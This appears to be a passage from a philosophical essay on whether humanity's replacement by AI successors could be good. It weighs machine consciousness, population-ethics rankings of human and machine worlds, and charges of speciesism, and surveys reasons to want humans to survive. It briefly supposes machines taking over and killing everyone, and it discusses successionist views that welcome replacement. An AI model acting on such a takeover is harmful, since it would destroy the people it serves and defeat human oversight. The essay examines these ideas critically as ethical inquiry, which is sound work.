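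A machine's fate may matter, however, even if the machine feels nothing. In a podcast interview introduced by Qureshi and Wiblin, the Oxford moral philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that consciousness may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a being to matter morally. A conscious creature on the sea floor that experienced only a faint brightness from the sun might not matter morally. A being with real desires could arguably do well or badly depending on whether they were fulfilled, and it might be possible to have desires without experiences. Mogensen allows that a desire may require some positive or negative emotion, but he thinks there are reasons to believe that emotions could also exist without consciousness.

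If he is right, some machines that feel nothing could still benefit. To keep the test clear, the machines in the Unfeeling World should also lack desires of this kind. They may have goals, as a chess program has the goal of winning, but succeeding or failing is neither better nor worse for them. Nobody has a reliable way to tell when a goal becomes a desire.

### Which of these worlds would people get?

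Nobody knows whether the machines that might outlast humanity would feel anything. *Losing the Future*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers a "top guess" that consciousness will prove unnecessary for efficiency. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 by estimating which moves were most likely to win. Deep Blue would not have played better if its makers had rebuilt it to seek pleasure and avoid pain. The supplement allows that the most efficient form of some very deep kind of thinking might be conscious. But a superintelligence that wanted to fill space with tiny titanium cubes would probably not need to use most of its matter and energy for such thinking.

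Chess is a narrow task, so Deep Blue is limited evidence about minds that have to handle many kinds of task. Barnett's opposite suspicion, that consciousness arises easily in complex minds, relies on comparing octopuses with humans, which are both animals with nervous systems. Asking the machines won't settle the question either, because language models learned from human writing and could describe sadness fluently whether or not they had ever been sad. By Mogensen's argument, even a perfect test for consciousness might not identify every machine whose interests count.

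This uncertainty is especially serious for anyone who would let humanity end in the hope of a Flourishing World. The successors might feel and want nothing, which would result in an Unfeeling World where nobody could regret the mistake, or they might suffer with no humans left to help them.

### What Land has to say about each world

Land values intelligence that keeps improving itself, and his account of what is good gives no weight to experience. He can't accept the beneficiary claim, that something is good only if it is good for someone, because on his view a powerful mind would be good even if nothing were good for it or for anyone else. G. E. Moore took a similar view of beauty in his early work, where he argued that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if no one ever saw either.

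Moore's method of imagining things in isolation can therefore test Land's view too. We can imagine two planets of machines with no feelings or desires. The machines on the first prove deeper theorems every year, and those on the second sort gravel. Many readers will prefer the first planet, but a doubter can say that these readers are imagining how it would feel to understand the proofs. Land also rejects purposes from outside nature, so he can't easily say that intelligence is good whatever anyone wants.

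If we set that difficulty aside, the Empty World is worthless by Land's standard, however beautiful it is, unless something intelligent might one day arise there. The Unfeeling World is a waste if its machines have settled on making paperclips, but if they keep getting more intelligent, it is excellent, even with no one there to enjoy it.

Land would value the Flourishing World for its intelligence, not for its machines' happiness. He would think less of it if the contented machines lost interest in improving themselves.

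The Suffering World is the most awkward case for Land. By his standard, its misery doesn't count against it, and if pain drove the machines to think harder, he would have to count the pain as useful. He might accept this calmly, since he has written that everything of value was "built in Hell". He could instead concede that suffering is bad in itself, as nearly everyone believes. But then experience would matter, and he would need to explain why the happiness of the machines in the Flourishing World, or of human beings in our own, has no value.

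## Can worlds with and without humans be ranked?

Happy machines could make a world without humans good, but whether it would be better or worse than a world with humans is a separate question. Faggella thinks the right machines would make it better, and most people who dread Land's future think it would be worse. Some philosophers would reject both answers because they deny that worlds with different inhabitants can be ranked. To decide who is right, we need an axiology, a theory of which outcomes are better than others.

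### What a ranking needs

If a ranking places world A at least as high as world B, and B at least as high as world C, it must place A at least as high as C. But it doesn't have to cover every pair. A family tree, for example, places a grandmother above her granddaughter but neither of two cousins above the other. Two worlds are incomparable if neither is at least as good as the other.

Being incomparable is different from being equally good. If two piles of coins are worth the same, adding a penny to one makes it worth more. But if a student can't say whether medicine or music would be the better career, raising doctors' pay by ten pounds a year usually won't settle the question.

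Most theories that rank worlds start from welfare, a number that measures how well a life goes for the one who lives it. As Greaves explains in *Population axiology*, they hold other possible values fixed, such as whether people get what they deserve. A welfare of 1 has to mean the same for a machine as for a person, and some theories also need a zero, usually the point above which a life is worth living. Land would reject all these theories because none gives intelligence any weight of its own, but they are the obvious place to start for anyone who cares how lives go.

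Take two worlds, and for now count only future beings. In World H, 8 billion humans each have a welfare of 5. World M has no humans and a trillion machine minds, each with a welfare of 1 if they are conscious. If they aren't conscious, assume that nothing in World M has any welfare.

These figures are only illustrative, but a trillion is not absurd, since software is easy to copy. Caviola and Saad asked experts how long after the first digital mind the combined welfare capacity of all such minds would match that of a trillion humans (*Futures with Digital Minds*, 2025, described in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, 2026). The welfare level of 1 is more of a guess. Views in the survey range from machine welfare being slightly positive in expectation to positive welfare not existing at all.

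### Adding up lives

The total view is the simplest. If a world contains *n* beings with welfare *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, then

value = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ

World H scores 4 × 10¹⁰. World M scores 10¹², or 25 times as much, if its machines are conscious. If the chance that they are conscious is *p*, M's expected total is *p* × 10¹², which exceeds H's total whenever *p* is more than 4%. On this view, someone who thinks it 95% likely that the machines feel nothing should still favour the world without humans.

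The result is an example of Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. However happy a population is, the total view ranks it below some larger population in which every life is barely worth living. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) discusses a version of the view that avoids this by dividing welfare into higher goods and lower pleasures. It compares worlds by their higher goods and uses lower pleasures only to break ties. If humans have friendship and science while the machines have only mild contentment, H ranks higher however many machines there are. But then the slightest amount of a higher good outweighs any amount of lower pleasure, and a world of machines that were better than us at friendship and science would rank above H.

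The average view divides the total by the number of beings:

value = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ) / *n*

H now ranks higher, with an average of 5 against 1. But a world with a single hermit at welfare 6 would rank above H. An empty world has no average, since 0 divided by 0 is undefined. M might be empty, so its expected average can't be calculated either.

Critical-level views keep the total but subtract a fixed amount, *c*, for each life:

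value = (*w*₁ − *c*) + (*w*₂ − *c*) + … + (*w*ₙ − *c*)

A new life improves the world only if its welfare is above *c*. With *c* at 2, each human in H adds 3 and each conscious machine in M subtracts 1, so H scores 2.4 × 10¹⁰ and M scores −10¹². An empty world, which scores 0, would be better than M, and M itself would be better if its machines felt nothing. But H and M score the same when *c* is about 0.97, and M scores higher when *c* is below that.

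Critical-level views avoid the Repugnant Conclusion as Parfit stated it, but they have a disturbing consequence that philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion. With *c* at 2, a hundred billion machines in misery at welfare −5 score −7 × 10¹¹, which is better than the −10¹² for M, where a trillion machines all have lives worth living.

Critical-level views also depend on what counts as one life. The philosopher Elliott Thornley illustrates this with a man called Tut, whose life may or may not resume in the future. Whether new welfare belongs to a resumed life or a new one matters on a critical-level view but not on the total view. Software that people can pause and restart would raise this problem constantly. Suppose the trillion minds in M are 100 billion minds that each run ten times, gaining 1 unit of welfare each time. The total is still 10¹². But with *c* at 2, each mind adds 8, whereas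 its ten runs would subtract 10 if they counted as separate lives. M's score therefore rises from −10¹² to 8 × 10¹¹, well above H's.

### Counting the dead

Roughly 100 billion people have already lived and died, and nothing in the average view itself says we should leave them out. If their average welfare was 3, the scores look like this:

| | World H | World M, if conscious | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
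| Total, future only | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹² | 0 |
| Critical level of 2, future only | 2.4 × 10¹⁰ | −10¹² | 0 |
| Average, future only | 5 | 1 | undefined |
| Average, with past people | 3.15 | 1.18 | 3 |

On the total and critical-level views, counting past people adds the same amount to every world, so it can't change their order. On the average view, it gives the empty future a score and puts it between H and M. If past people had an average welfare of only 0.5, H would score 0.83 and M would score 0.95, so M would rank higher. The choice between humans and machines would then depend partly on how good past people's lives were, which seems irrelevant.

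Including animals makes this worse. Mogensen points out that wild animals are the vast majority of beings that have ever had welfare, and that there is some reason to fear their lives are bad on average. Tarsney and Thomas show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that when the unaffected population is very large, the average view behaves like a critical-level view whose critical level is that population's average welfare. M therefore ranks higher if that average is below about 0.97. If it is −10, even adding miserable machines with welfare of −5 counts as an improvement.

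### Is it better to exist than never to exist?

The views so far add up welfare without asking whether anyone is better off in one world than in the other. Person-affecting views make that essential. On these views, a world can't be an improvement on another unless there is somebody for whom it is better. If A > B means that A is better than B, and A >ᵢ B means that A is better than B for individual *i*, the rule is

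A > B only if A >ᵢ B for at least one *i* in A or B

Nobody lives in both H and M. So the rule allows a ranking only if existing can be better for someone than never existing.

Jan Narveson, whose *Utilitarianism and new generations* (1967) started much of this debate, thought the comparison made no sense. In reply to the claim that a baby is happier for having been born, he asked, "with whom, or with what, are we comparing his new state of bliss?" The baby wasn't less happy before, because it didn't exist. Narveson concluded that we have reason to make existing people happy but no reason to create new people because they would be happy.

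John Broome, an Oxford philosopher, gave a tighter argument. Suppose it is better for a woman to live than never to have lived. Then never living would have been worse for her. But in that case there would have been nobody for it to be worse for, so the supposition must be false.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, reply that the second step doesn't follow. "Better for" relates two possible outcomes and a person. Since the woman exists, all three are available, and it can be true now that never existing is worse for her than her life. If she had never existed, she would have been missing from the relation, so nothing would have been better or worse for her.

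They also explain how to make the comparison without giving a non-existent person a welfare level. They imagine that the woman has a guardian angel who cares only about her. The angel will prefer, for her sake, that she exists if her life is worth living, and that she doesn't if it is a life of unrelieved agony.

The point about three things answers Broome's argument, which requires the comparison to hold in a world where the woman doesn't exist. The guardian angel argument is less convincing, because someone who agrees with Narveson may doubt that an angel can prefer, for a person's own sake, that she exist. Parfit took a middle position, which Bykvist also defends in *The Benefits of Coming into Existence*. On this view, creating someone can be good for her if her life contains good things, but it can't make her better off than she would otherwise have been.

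Even if Arrhenius and Rabinowicz are right, a person-affecting view doesn't determine which world is better. H is better for 8 billion humans, and M is better for a trillion machines. The view requires only that the better world be better for someone, so it allows either answer. To choose, we have to weigh the humans' gains against the machines', and simply adding them up is what the total view does.

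Their position also makes the Repugnant Conclusion harder to avoid. Suppose a world has ten people at welfare 10. If they are raised to 11 and 990 people are added at welfare 1, the original ten are better off, and so are the newcomers if existing is better for them than never existing. Giving all thousand people a welfare of 1.2 would then make the distribution equal and raise the total from 1,100 to 1,200. If each step is an improvement, a world of a thousand people at 1.2 is better than a world of ten at 10. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz acknowledge the problem and suggest that readers might accept the conclusion or become more cautious about principles that seem irresistible.

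### How far incomparability spreads

Someone who accepts the person-affecting rule but agrees with Narveson about existence must treat H and M as incomparable. Neither world is better than the other for anyone, so neither can be better under the rule. They can't be equally good either, because then raising the welfare of the same trillion machines from 1 to 2 would make M better than H. The rule forbids that too, since M still wouldn't be better than H for anyone.

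This view could appeal to a reader who distrusts both Land and his critics, because neither side could claim that its favoured future was better. But it also rules out comparisons far beyond their dispute. If a trillion machines live in bliss in one future and a trillion different machines live in agony in another, the view implies that neither future is better, because no machine exists in both. Greaves plausibly calls the same result for human populations "obviously absurd".

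Less sweeping views can rank these two futures. David Heyd thinks that any difference in who exists makes two worlds incomparable, but even he can say that bliss is better if the same machines exist in both. If the machines are different but equal in number, Heyd can't rank the futures. Ralf Bader can, because he thinks only a difference in numbers makes worlds incomparable. But he can't say that a trillion happy machines are better than a trillion and one machines in agony.

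Critical-range views handle this case better. *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, by Thornley, defines them by replacing the single critical level with a range. One world is better than another only if it scores higher at every level in the range. If the range runs from 0.5 to 2, M scores 5 × 10¹¹ at 0.5 and H only 3.6 × 10¹⁰, but H scores higher at 2, so the two are incomparable. A trillion machines at welfare 5 score higher than a trillion at −5 at every level, and adding one machine to either side would not change that. So people can be unable to rank a human world against a mildly happy machine world and still be sure that happy machines are better than suffering ones.

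Broome rejects existence comparisons but doesn't accept the person-affecting rule, so he can rank worlds by what is good absolutely. In the abstract of *Cost-benefit analysis and population* (2000), he argues that there is only one level at which adding a person is neutral, though that level may be very vague. On his view, H and M could still have a definite order, but if the vagueness covered levels on both sides of 0.97, it would be indeterminate which was better.

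### Benatar's asymmetry

David Benatar, a philosopher at the University of Cape Town, ranks an empty world above both H and any version of M whose machines feel pain. His argument rests on four claims, which he defends in *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012):

- The presence of pain is bad.
- The presence of pleasure is good.
- The absence of pain is good, even if nobody is there to enjoy it.
- The absence of pleasure is not bad unless it deprives somebody.

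Benatar argues that never existing is better than living because it avoids pain, and that the missing pleasure doesn't count against it because nobody would be deprived. Existing therefore has a disadvantage and no advantages over never existing, so he concludes that it is always a harm, however pleasant the life. In a passage that The New York Review of Books quotes, he says that one day things will be "the way they should be", with no people.

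In support, Benatar points out that we are sad for strangers who suffer far away but not for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island. Most people also think it would be wrong to create a child who was sure to be miserable, but don't think anyone has a duty to create a happy one.

The third claim is puzzling because it isn't clear for whom the absence of pain is good. According to For the Love of Wisdom, a philosophy website, Benatar told the philosopher Elizabeth Harman that he means good for the person who would have existed, not good absolutely. He explains that the absence of pain is better than its presence when we judge by the interests of the person who exists in the other scenario. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the fourth claim harder to defend, because if that person's interests count when we judge the absence of pain, we need a reason not to count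 them when we judge the absence of pleasure.

Mogensen argues that the conclusion doesn't follow even if all four claims are true. Benatar says that a life with some pleasure and no pain would be neither better nor worse than never existing. Suppose one such life has a pleasure of 1 in each of two periods, while a different life has a pleasure of 5 in the first period and a mild pain of 1 in the second. Most people would think the second life better for the person who lives it. If it is, it can't be worse than never existing, because it is better than a life that is no worse than never existing. Benatar could avoid this result only by denying that a lot of pleasure can ever be worth a little pain, as when the view from a mountain is worth a hard climb.

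Benatar says that the amounts of pain and pleasure in a life make no difference, because a life has no advantage over never existing. He therefore assumes that something bad combined with something neutral must be bad overall. Mogensen's example gives us good reason to doubt that.

Benatar's asymmetry applies equally to conscious machines, though he is sometimes grouped with people who welcome AI as our replacement. Creating a trillion machines that each felt a little pain would be a trillion harms. If engineers could build machines that felt pleasure and never pain, then by his principles a world of them would be no worse than an empty world, and better than ours.

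Crooked Timber's *Better Never to Have Been* (2008) explains that Benatar wants people to bring about human extinction only by permissible means, such as not having children, and not by murder.

### End states and whole histories

M can come about in different ways. In one history, people choose to have no more children, live out their lives at welfare 5, and leave the planet to their machines. In another, the machines take over next year and kill everyone, so the 8 billion people alive today have lives at only welfare 2. A thousand years from now, the two worlds would look the same.

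Axiologies normally rank whole histories, from the remote past to the remote future, so they can take account of how present people fare. In the violent history, each present person loses 3 units, a total loss of 2.4 × 10¹⁰. On the total view, M is now better than H only if the chance of consciousness is above 6.4%, instead of 4%. That isn't a big change, considering that everyone dies. (Whether killing them would be wrong, even if the result were better, is a separate question.)

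Present people matter far more on a person-affecting view that ignores the welfare of those who exist in only one of the histories. On this view, the violent history is worse than H because it is worse for everyone alive today. But the same view would favour M if the machines raised present people's welfare from 5 to 6 before the last of them died of old age. The absence of later human generations wouldn't count against M.

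There is also a problem with consistency. Broome's *The Value of a Person* calls the idea behind this view the constituency principle. When one outcome contains an extra person with a good life, we should compare the outcomes only by how they affect the people who exist in both. The principle sounds sensible, but if we extend it to many extra beings, it can lead us round in a circle. Consider three histories:

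- In A, 8 billion people have a welfare of 5, and there are no machines.
- In B, the same people still have 5, and a trillion machines have 1.
- In C, the same people have only 2, and the same machines have 1.1.

A and B are equally good, because the people who exist in both fare the same. C is better than B, because the machines gain 10¹¹ in total while the people lose only 2.4 × 10¹⁰, and welfare is also more equal. But A is better than C, because the people who exist in both are better off in A. These rankings form a cycle, like the preferences of Omohundro's driver, who went from Memphis to New York to Chicago and back.

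A supporter could reply that adding machines makes A and B incomparable, not equally good. That breaks the circle, but it also means that C is not worse than A, even though 8 billion people have lost most of what made their lives good. If A were better than C, it would also be better than B, and adding the machines would not have been neutral. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls this kind of neutrality greedy because it can cancel out bad things. People who adopt a person-affecting view to stop machines' happiness from outweighing human losses may find that adding machines can still cancel those losses.

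Another version counts only beings who will exist whatever we choose, which has implausible implications for machines. Imagine a company that can build a happy machine, build a miserable one slightly more cheaply, or build none. Because the company could build none, the machine's welfare doesn't count, and the miserable machine is the best option if the saving benefits someone who will exist anyway. If the company had to build one of the two, the machine's welfare would count and the happy machine would be better. It is hard to believe that removing an option nobody takes could change which of the other two is better.

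### The price of an answer

Most of these views allow us to rank human and machine worlds. However, the total view implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and a critical-level view implies the Sadistic Conclusion. On the average view, the ranking can depend on distant and ancient lives. Only a person-affecting view that also denies existence comparisons rules out the ranking entirely, and on that view a blissful future isn't better than an agonizing one with different inhabitants. A critical-range view avoids that problem, but it leaves H and M unranked in our example.

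A better theory might avoid some of these drawbacks, but not all of them. Several philosophers have proved impossibility theorems, each showing that no axiology can satisfy every condition on some list of attractive ones. Every list includes avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion, or something close to it, so a person who accepts that conclusion avoids the conflict in every theorem. This is a respectable argument for the total view, but the theorems don't show that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is the right condition to give up. Someone who finds that conclusion incredible could give up a different condition.

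It is also unclear what to do while we remain unsure which theory is right. One proposal is to weight each theory's verdict by how likely we think the theory is. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, show that as the number of lives grows, this method increasingly favours the verdicts of the total and critical-level views, even if we think those views unlikely. But these two views rank H and M in opposite orders. If the machines are certainly conscious, M is ahead by 9.6 × 10¹¹ on the total view, while H is ahead by 1.02 × 10¹² on the critical-level view with a critical level of 2. If we measure value in the same units on both views and ignore the other theories, M ranks higher only if we think the total view is at least 1.07 times as likely as the critical-level view, and few people could say how likely they think each view is that precisely.

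## Is it a prejudice to want humans to survive?

The theories that rank worlds by welfare count a machine's happiness the same as a person's. Most people would still side with the humans, and some who welcome AI call this a prejudice. The best-known accusation came from Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. In *Ego, fear and money*, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) describe an argument between Page and Elon Musk at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. Page said people would merge with machines, and many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk answered that the machines would destroy humanity. Page then called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future.

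*Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk told a court in April 2026 that OpenAI, which he helped to found, exists because of this remark. The details of the story are not entirely certain. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* reports that Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places the quarrel at a party in 2013. Whenever Page made the charge, it deserves an answer because it draws on a serious argument about animals.

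### What Singer's argument supports

The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism", and the Australian philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer defines it, in words that Hear This Idea's *Peter Singer on Speciesism, Lockdown Ethics, and Controversial Ideas* quotes, as "a prejudice or attitude of bias" towards the interests of one's own species and against those of others. Singer (1974), in *All Animals Are Equal*, begins with the campaigns against racism and sexism and argues roughly like this:

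1. People differ in intelligence, strength and moral capacity, and racism and sexism would be wrong whatever those differences turned out to be.
2. So human equality can't depend on equal ability. It is a rule about how to treat people, which tells us to give equal weight to equal interests.
3. Any being that can suffer or enjoy its life has interests.
4. Species is no better a reason than race for giving an interest less weight.
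5. A pig's pain therefore counts as much as an equally bad human pain.

The conclusion allows us to treat pigs and people differently. A pig has no interest in voting, for example, so denying it a vote doesn't wrong it.

If digital minds can suffer, Singer's argument covers them too, and a person who ignored their pain because they run on silicon would be making the mistake he describes. But eight billion humans have an interest in staying alive, and giving moral weight to machines doesn't make that interest count any less. Page's picture of the future also fits badly with Singer's argument. If the most intelligent beings deserve to win because of their intelligence, then how much someone counts depends on ability, which is what Singer set out to deny.

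Singer is a utilitarian, however, and a utilitarian who adds up welfare might approve of replacing people with a larger number of happy machines. That conclusion depends on adding up welfare. Someone who gives equal weight to equal interests could still reject the replacement if they believe that every being with plans for its future has a right to life.

Singer has criticised a similar argument about farming. The Victorian writer Leslie Stephen claimed that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig, since without it there would be no pigs. In *Taking Life* (2011), Singer imagines a society that rears human clones for their organs and spends the proceeds on rearing more. Its defenders could say that the clones have a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for organs. Readers who find this monstrous can't easily accept Stephen's defence of bacon without being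 speciesist. They should also be suspicious of the claim that killing people would be all right if happy machines replaced them, because it too treats a new life as compensation for ending an old one.

### Which side are you on?

The English philosopher Bernard Williams openly favoured human beings and thought he had nothing to apologise for. In *The Human Prejudice*, an essay that came out after his death in 2003, he begins with the old belief that humans matter to the universe. Renaissance writers praised man as the most perfect creature, while Luther thought him hideously fallen, but both assumed that God was watching. Bertrand Russell kept part of this picture when he lamented how tiny people are in a vast and pitiless cosmos. Williams thinks Russell was in a muddle, because we can fail a test of cosmic importance only if there is one. (The philosopher Frank Ramsey said the size of the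 universe impressed him less than it did his friends, perhaps, Williams suggests, because he weighed 240 pounds.)

A person can put humans first without believing that they have special importance in the universe. Humans matter more to us, and Williams thinks this is no more surprising than the fact that we are the ones discussing it. He applies the same reasoning to anyone who says it is simply better for intelligence and technology to flourish. Insects have diversified more spectacularly than any other animals, so it isn't clear why a neutral judge would prefer our achievements to theirs. This is a difficulty for Land, who admires intelligence above all.

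*Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of notes on the essay, makes the fair objection that critics of speciesism don't need a cosmic point of view either. A woman who decides that a pig's pain matters as much as hers is also deciding as a human being, so the absence of a cosmic judge doesn't favour Williams over Singer.

Williams needs some other way to show that loyalty to humanity is unlike racism, and he gives two. The first is that "it's a human being" is already a reason to help, so when we hear that there are human beings in a burning building, we try to rescue them without asking what they are like. Racists who had to justify themselves usually said more than "he's black", and what they added, about intelligence or character, was false and served to protect their own position. The second is that oppressed people can speak for themselves, whereas animals never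 will, so the only question about animals is how we should treat them.

Machines that can argue would remove this last difference. Williams anticipated the problem in a thought experiment about aliens. Suppose benevolent, reasonable aliens arrive who are much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They offer to rid us painlessly of our prejudices, along with some of our cultural peculiarities. Some people will collaborate on principle, and others will resist under the banner "Defend humanity". Then suppose the aliens conclude, after fair study, that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Williams doesn't see how people who have given up the human prejudice could be sure that their reluctance to go wasn't just another prejudice. He thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

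*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) quotes Singer's reply: "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thinks it far-fetched that a fair judge would ever find no alternative to removing us, but if one did, we should accept the verdict. Singer has a point about the limits of loyalty. Germans who worked against their country in 1943 were right to do so, and Williams concedes that loyalty to a group often comes with lies and violence. But within limits, loyalty can still justify favouring one's own. A father may pay for his daughter's piano lessons and not for his neighbour's daughter's, although he may not harm the neighbour's daughter to provide them. In the same way, loyalty to humanity could justify keeping the human race going without justifying cruelty to a conscious machine.

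Williams also attacks the impartial observer many utilitarians imagine, who takes on all the suffering in the world equally. He thinks anyone who really did this, even for a few seconds, would want to annihilate the planet. Singer and the Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu answer that Williams has forgotten happiness, which the observer would take on too. Grau doubts that happiness would be much consolation, and cites the scene in *The Brothers Karamazov* in which Alyosha refuses to build a happy world on the torture of one child. That may be a reason not to make the observer our guide, but it isn't a reason to think that human survival is good, since an observer whom no amount of joy could console would want even the happiest human world to end.

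Savulescu objects that species is an arbitrary thing to care about, because it comes down to chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. He expects that we wouldn't much mind if we discovered that half the population had always been made of silicon. Grau agrees, but says this shows only that the biologist's concept of a species is the wrong one, since the silicon half would still be human beings in the everyday sense. This is a good defence of Williams, but it also broadens who can count as human. If neighbours made of silicon can be "one of us", then a future AI that had shared human life for long enough might be as well, and loyalty to humanity would include it.

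Loyalty to humans could be mistaken without being a prejudice. The philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that a speciesist view need not come from prejudice, and *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* defends the same conclusion with a different argument. When Page insulted Musk, he was therefore assuming that Musk's opinion came from prejudice, as well as that it was false.

### If nobody came after us

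Some reasons for wanting humans to survive don't depend on loyalty. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. He bets that even Page would support the humans. Native Americans weren't being racist when they didn't want English colonists to wipe them out, and Alexander thinks the rights to life, liberty and property explain both cases. He would be most willing to accept being replaced by AI if it happened without force.

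But suppose nobody uses force. People have fewer and fewer children, machines take over their work, and the last human dies peacefully at ninety. No one has violated her rights, yet many people would think something had gone badly wrong. The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler tries to explain why in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He asks readers to imagine that they will live out their normal lives, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. They would be appalled, even though the asteroid wouldn't shorten their own lives.

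People who knew that a disaster would end humanity would be distressed partly because their friends and children would die in it. To exclude this grief, Scheffler uses the premise of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone has become infertile. Nobody dies early, but no more people will be born. Scheffler expects that many activities would come to seem pointless. A scientist might stop looking for a cancer treatment that was forty years away, and a town might stop planting oaks. People already do such things knowing that they themselves will die. He concludes that in some ways the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

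Scheffler bases this psychological prediction on imagined cases, and it may be too gloomy. Harry Frankfurt replies in the same book that music and friendship would keep much of their value. Scheffler's argument can still hold if Frankfurt is right, because it requires only that a large part of what we care about depends on later generations.

### Keeping what already exists

G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher at Oxford, gave a different reason in his essay "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011). He thought it was a mistake to treat valuable things as mere containers of value. If a painting were only a container, its owner should burn it whenever that would produce a slightly better one. But someone who values a painting wants that painting to go on existing. Cohen therefore favoured keeping good things even when something somewhat better could replace them. He thought nobody had reason to conserve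 injustice, and he allowed that a large enough improvement could outweigh the loss of a good thing.

Cohen also distinguished this from private attachment. He owned an eraser that he had used for decades and would have hated to lose, but he didn't expect anyone else to care about it. By contrast, anyone who sees what is good about a medieval chapel has some reason to want it to last.

A parable from the recent online debate about AI illustrates Cohen's idea. A man walking in a forest meets a "forest successionist", who offers to replace the forest with one made of plastic plants and drones that will be greener and have more birdsong. The man says he likes real trees, which grow, smell good, shelter insects and rustle in the wind. The successionist promises that the replacement will do all of this to a greater degree, and calls him a backward hominid for hesitating.

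Several readers thought the successionist had the stronger argument. One of them said that plastic is an unfair example and that real forests could be much better than they are. Loggers have cut 96% of the old-growth redwood forest on America's west coast, and a fungus has almost wiped out the American chestnut in the east. This reader imagined a forest with redwood-sized trees, peaches and walnuts to pick, walkways high among the branches, bears that never attacked anyone and no mosquitoes.

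The forest does sound nice, and Cohen could welcome most of it. Bringing back the chestnuts would improve the existing forest, just as a vaccine improves the lives of people alive now, but felling every tree to make room for a better forest would replace it. Cohen's principle doesn't define exactly where improvement stops in cases between these, such as changing one tree a week for three hundred years. The reader with the walkways didn't want them everywhere, either, because variety has value too.

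### The value of humanity

In "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017), the philosopher Johann Frick agrees with Narveson that we have no reason to create people just because they would be happy. This seems to imply that nothing is wrong with there being no more people, but Frick argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, because of its capacity for language, reasoning, morality, art and science, and its sense of its own history. Anyone who values such a thing, he argues, has a reason to see that it lasts.

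Frick's view that humanity is valuable over and above its members explains why a person might want humanity to continue without wanting the largest possible population. Someone can likewise want tigers to survive without wanting as many as India could hold. The view also differs from Williams's loyalty, since one of his aliens could recognise humanity's value and want to preserve it. A sceptic could ask how a species can have this kind of value, and Frick's answer will persuade only people who already think that a language or a culture can have it.

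### Strange descendants

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people who want humans to survive have misunderstood what survival would involve. Our ancestors would have found many of our values shocking, and our distant descendants will probably be just as strange to us. If strangeness makes AIs bad heirs, it makes distant human descendants bad heirs too. In a 2023 essay quoted in *The penalty of Adams* (Ćirković, 2026), Hanson calls future AIs "literally our descendants" and says that fighting them for being strange would be a "huge evolutionary mistake".

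One reader of the forest parable also felt no more attachment to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to a civilization of AIs. Another reader asked him whether he would toss a coin to choose between having a baby and having a robot. The first reader replied that he didn't plan to have children and would rather spend the time on things like robots, although he didn't believe any existing robot was conscious.

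Hanson's appeal to evolution is weak, because AIs carry none of our genes. His point about strangeness is much better, but history only partly supports it. At Ain Mallaha in Israel, archaeologists found a person buried about 12,000 years ago with one hand resting on a puppy. Some 480 generations later, we can easily guess what whoever dug that grave felt. Beliefs about slavery and the gods have changed enormously since then, but grief and affection have not, presumably because human bodies and childhoods have stayed much the same.

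Hanson could reply that technology will soon let people redesign both. If so, a human future might lose these things too, and someone who cares about them should worry about redesigned humans as well as machines. But even very strange descendants would come from a long line of generations, each of which raised the next and could object to what it was becoming. Machines might one day belong to a similar line, if people raised them slowly and lived beside them. Hanson's argument therefore supports gradual change much better than it supports a sudden handover.

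AIs could also be our descendants without getting rid of us. Ćirković points out that bacteria did not die out when more complex cells evolved, and that birds and lizards still flourish alongside mammals. The other human species are a less reassuring precedent, because all of them have disappeared and Williams suspects that our ancestors were partly responsible.

### Defending one's own territory

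The forest parable recommends "territoriality", the view that people may protect themselves and have their own goals without first proving that those goals are the best ones.

One reader replied that an AI could say the same and claim everything within its reach. The founders of AI companies could say it too, the reader added, and refuse to let anyone's arguments interfere with their business. The reader thought territoriality would then amount to "might makes right", and that the AI would eventually be the mightiest.

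The reply succeeds against a claim to territory that has no limits. Williams quotes the German egoist Max Stirner, who held that a tiger that attacks him is in the right, and so is he when he strikes it down. On that view, people may fight the machines but have no grounds for complaint if they lose. Ordinary territorial rights are more limited, since my right to keep my house gives me no right to yours. If AIs claimed this kind of right, people could grant it without giving up their own. People would then have to respect it, which might mean that an owner could not delete a conscious program just to free up disk space.

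However, modest territorial rights don't settle who should have the rest of the galaxy, which nobody owns yet. The same reader observed that humanity could also lose control of its future without anyone violating property rights. Preventing that would take a shared rule, such as the levy on the faster lineage.

### Conscious and happy successors

If the successors were the machines of the Flourishing World, who have experiences and live well, Singer's principle would still protect everyone alive when they arrived, but it would not favor future humans over future machines. Alexander's rights would still apply too, but they would not rule out a peaceful ending. Anyone who felt Williams's loyalty would still feel it, just as a father still cares about his own children after learning that other people's children are happy.

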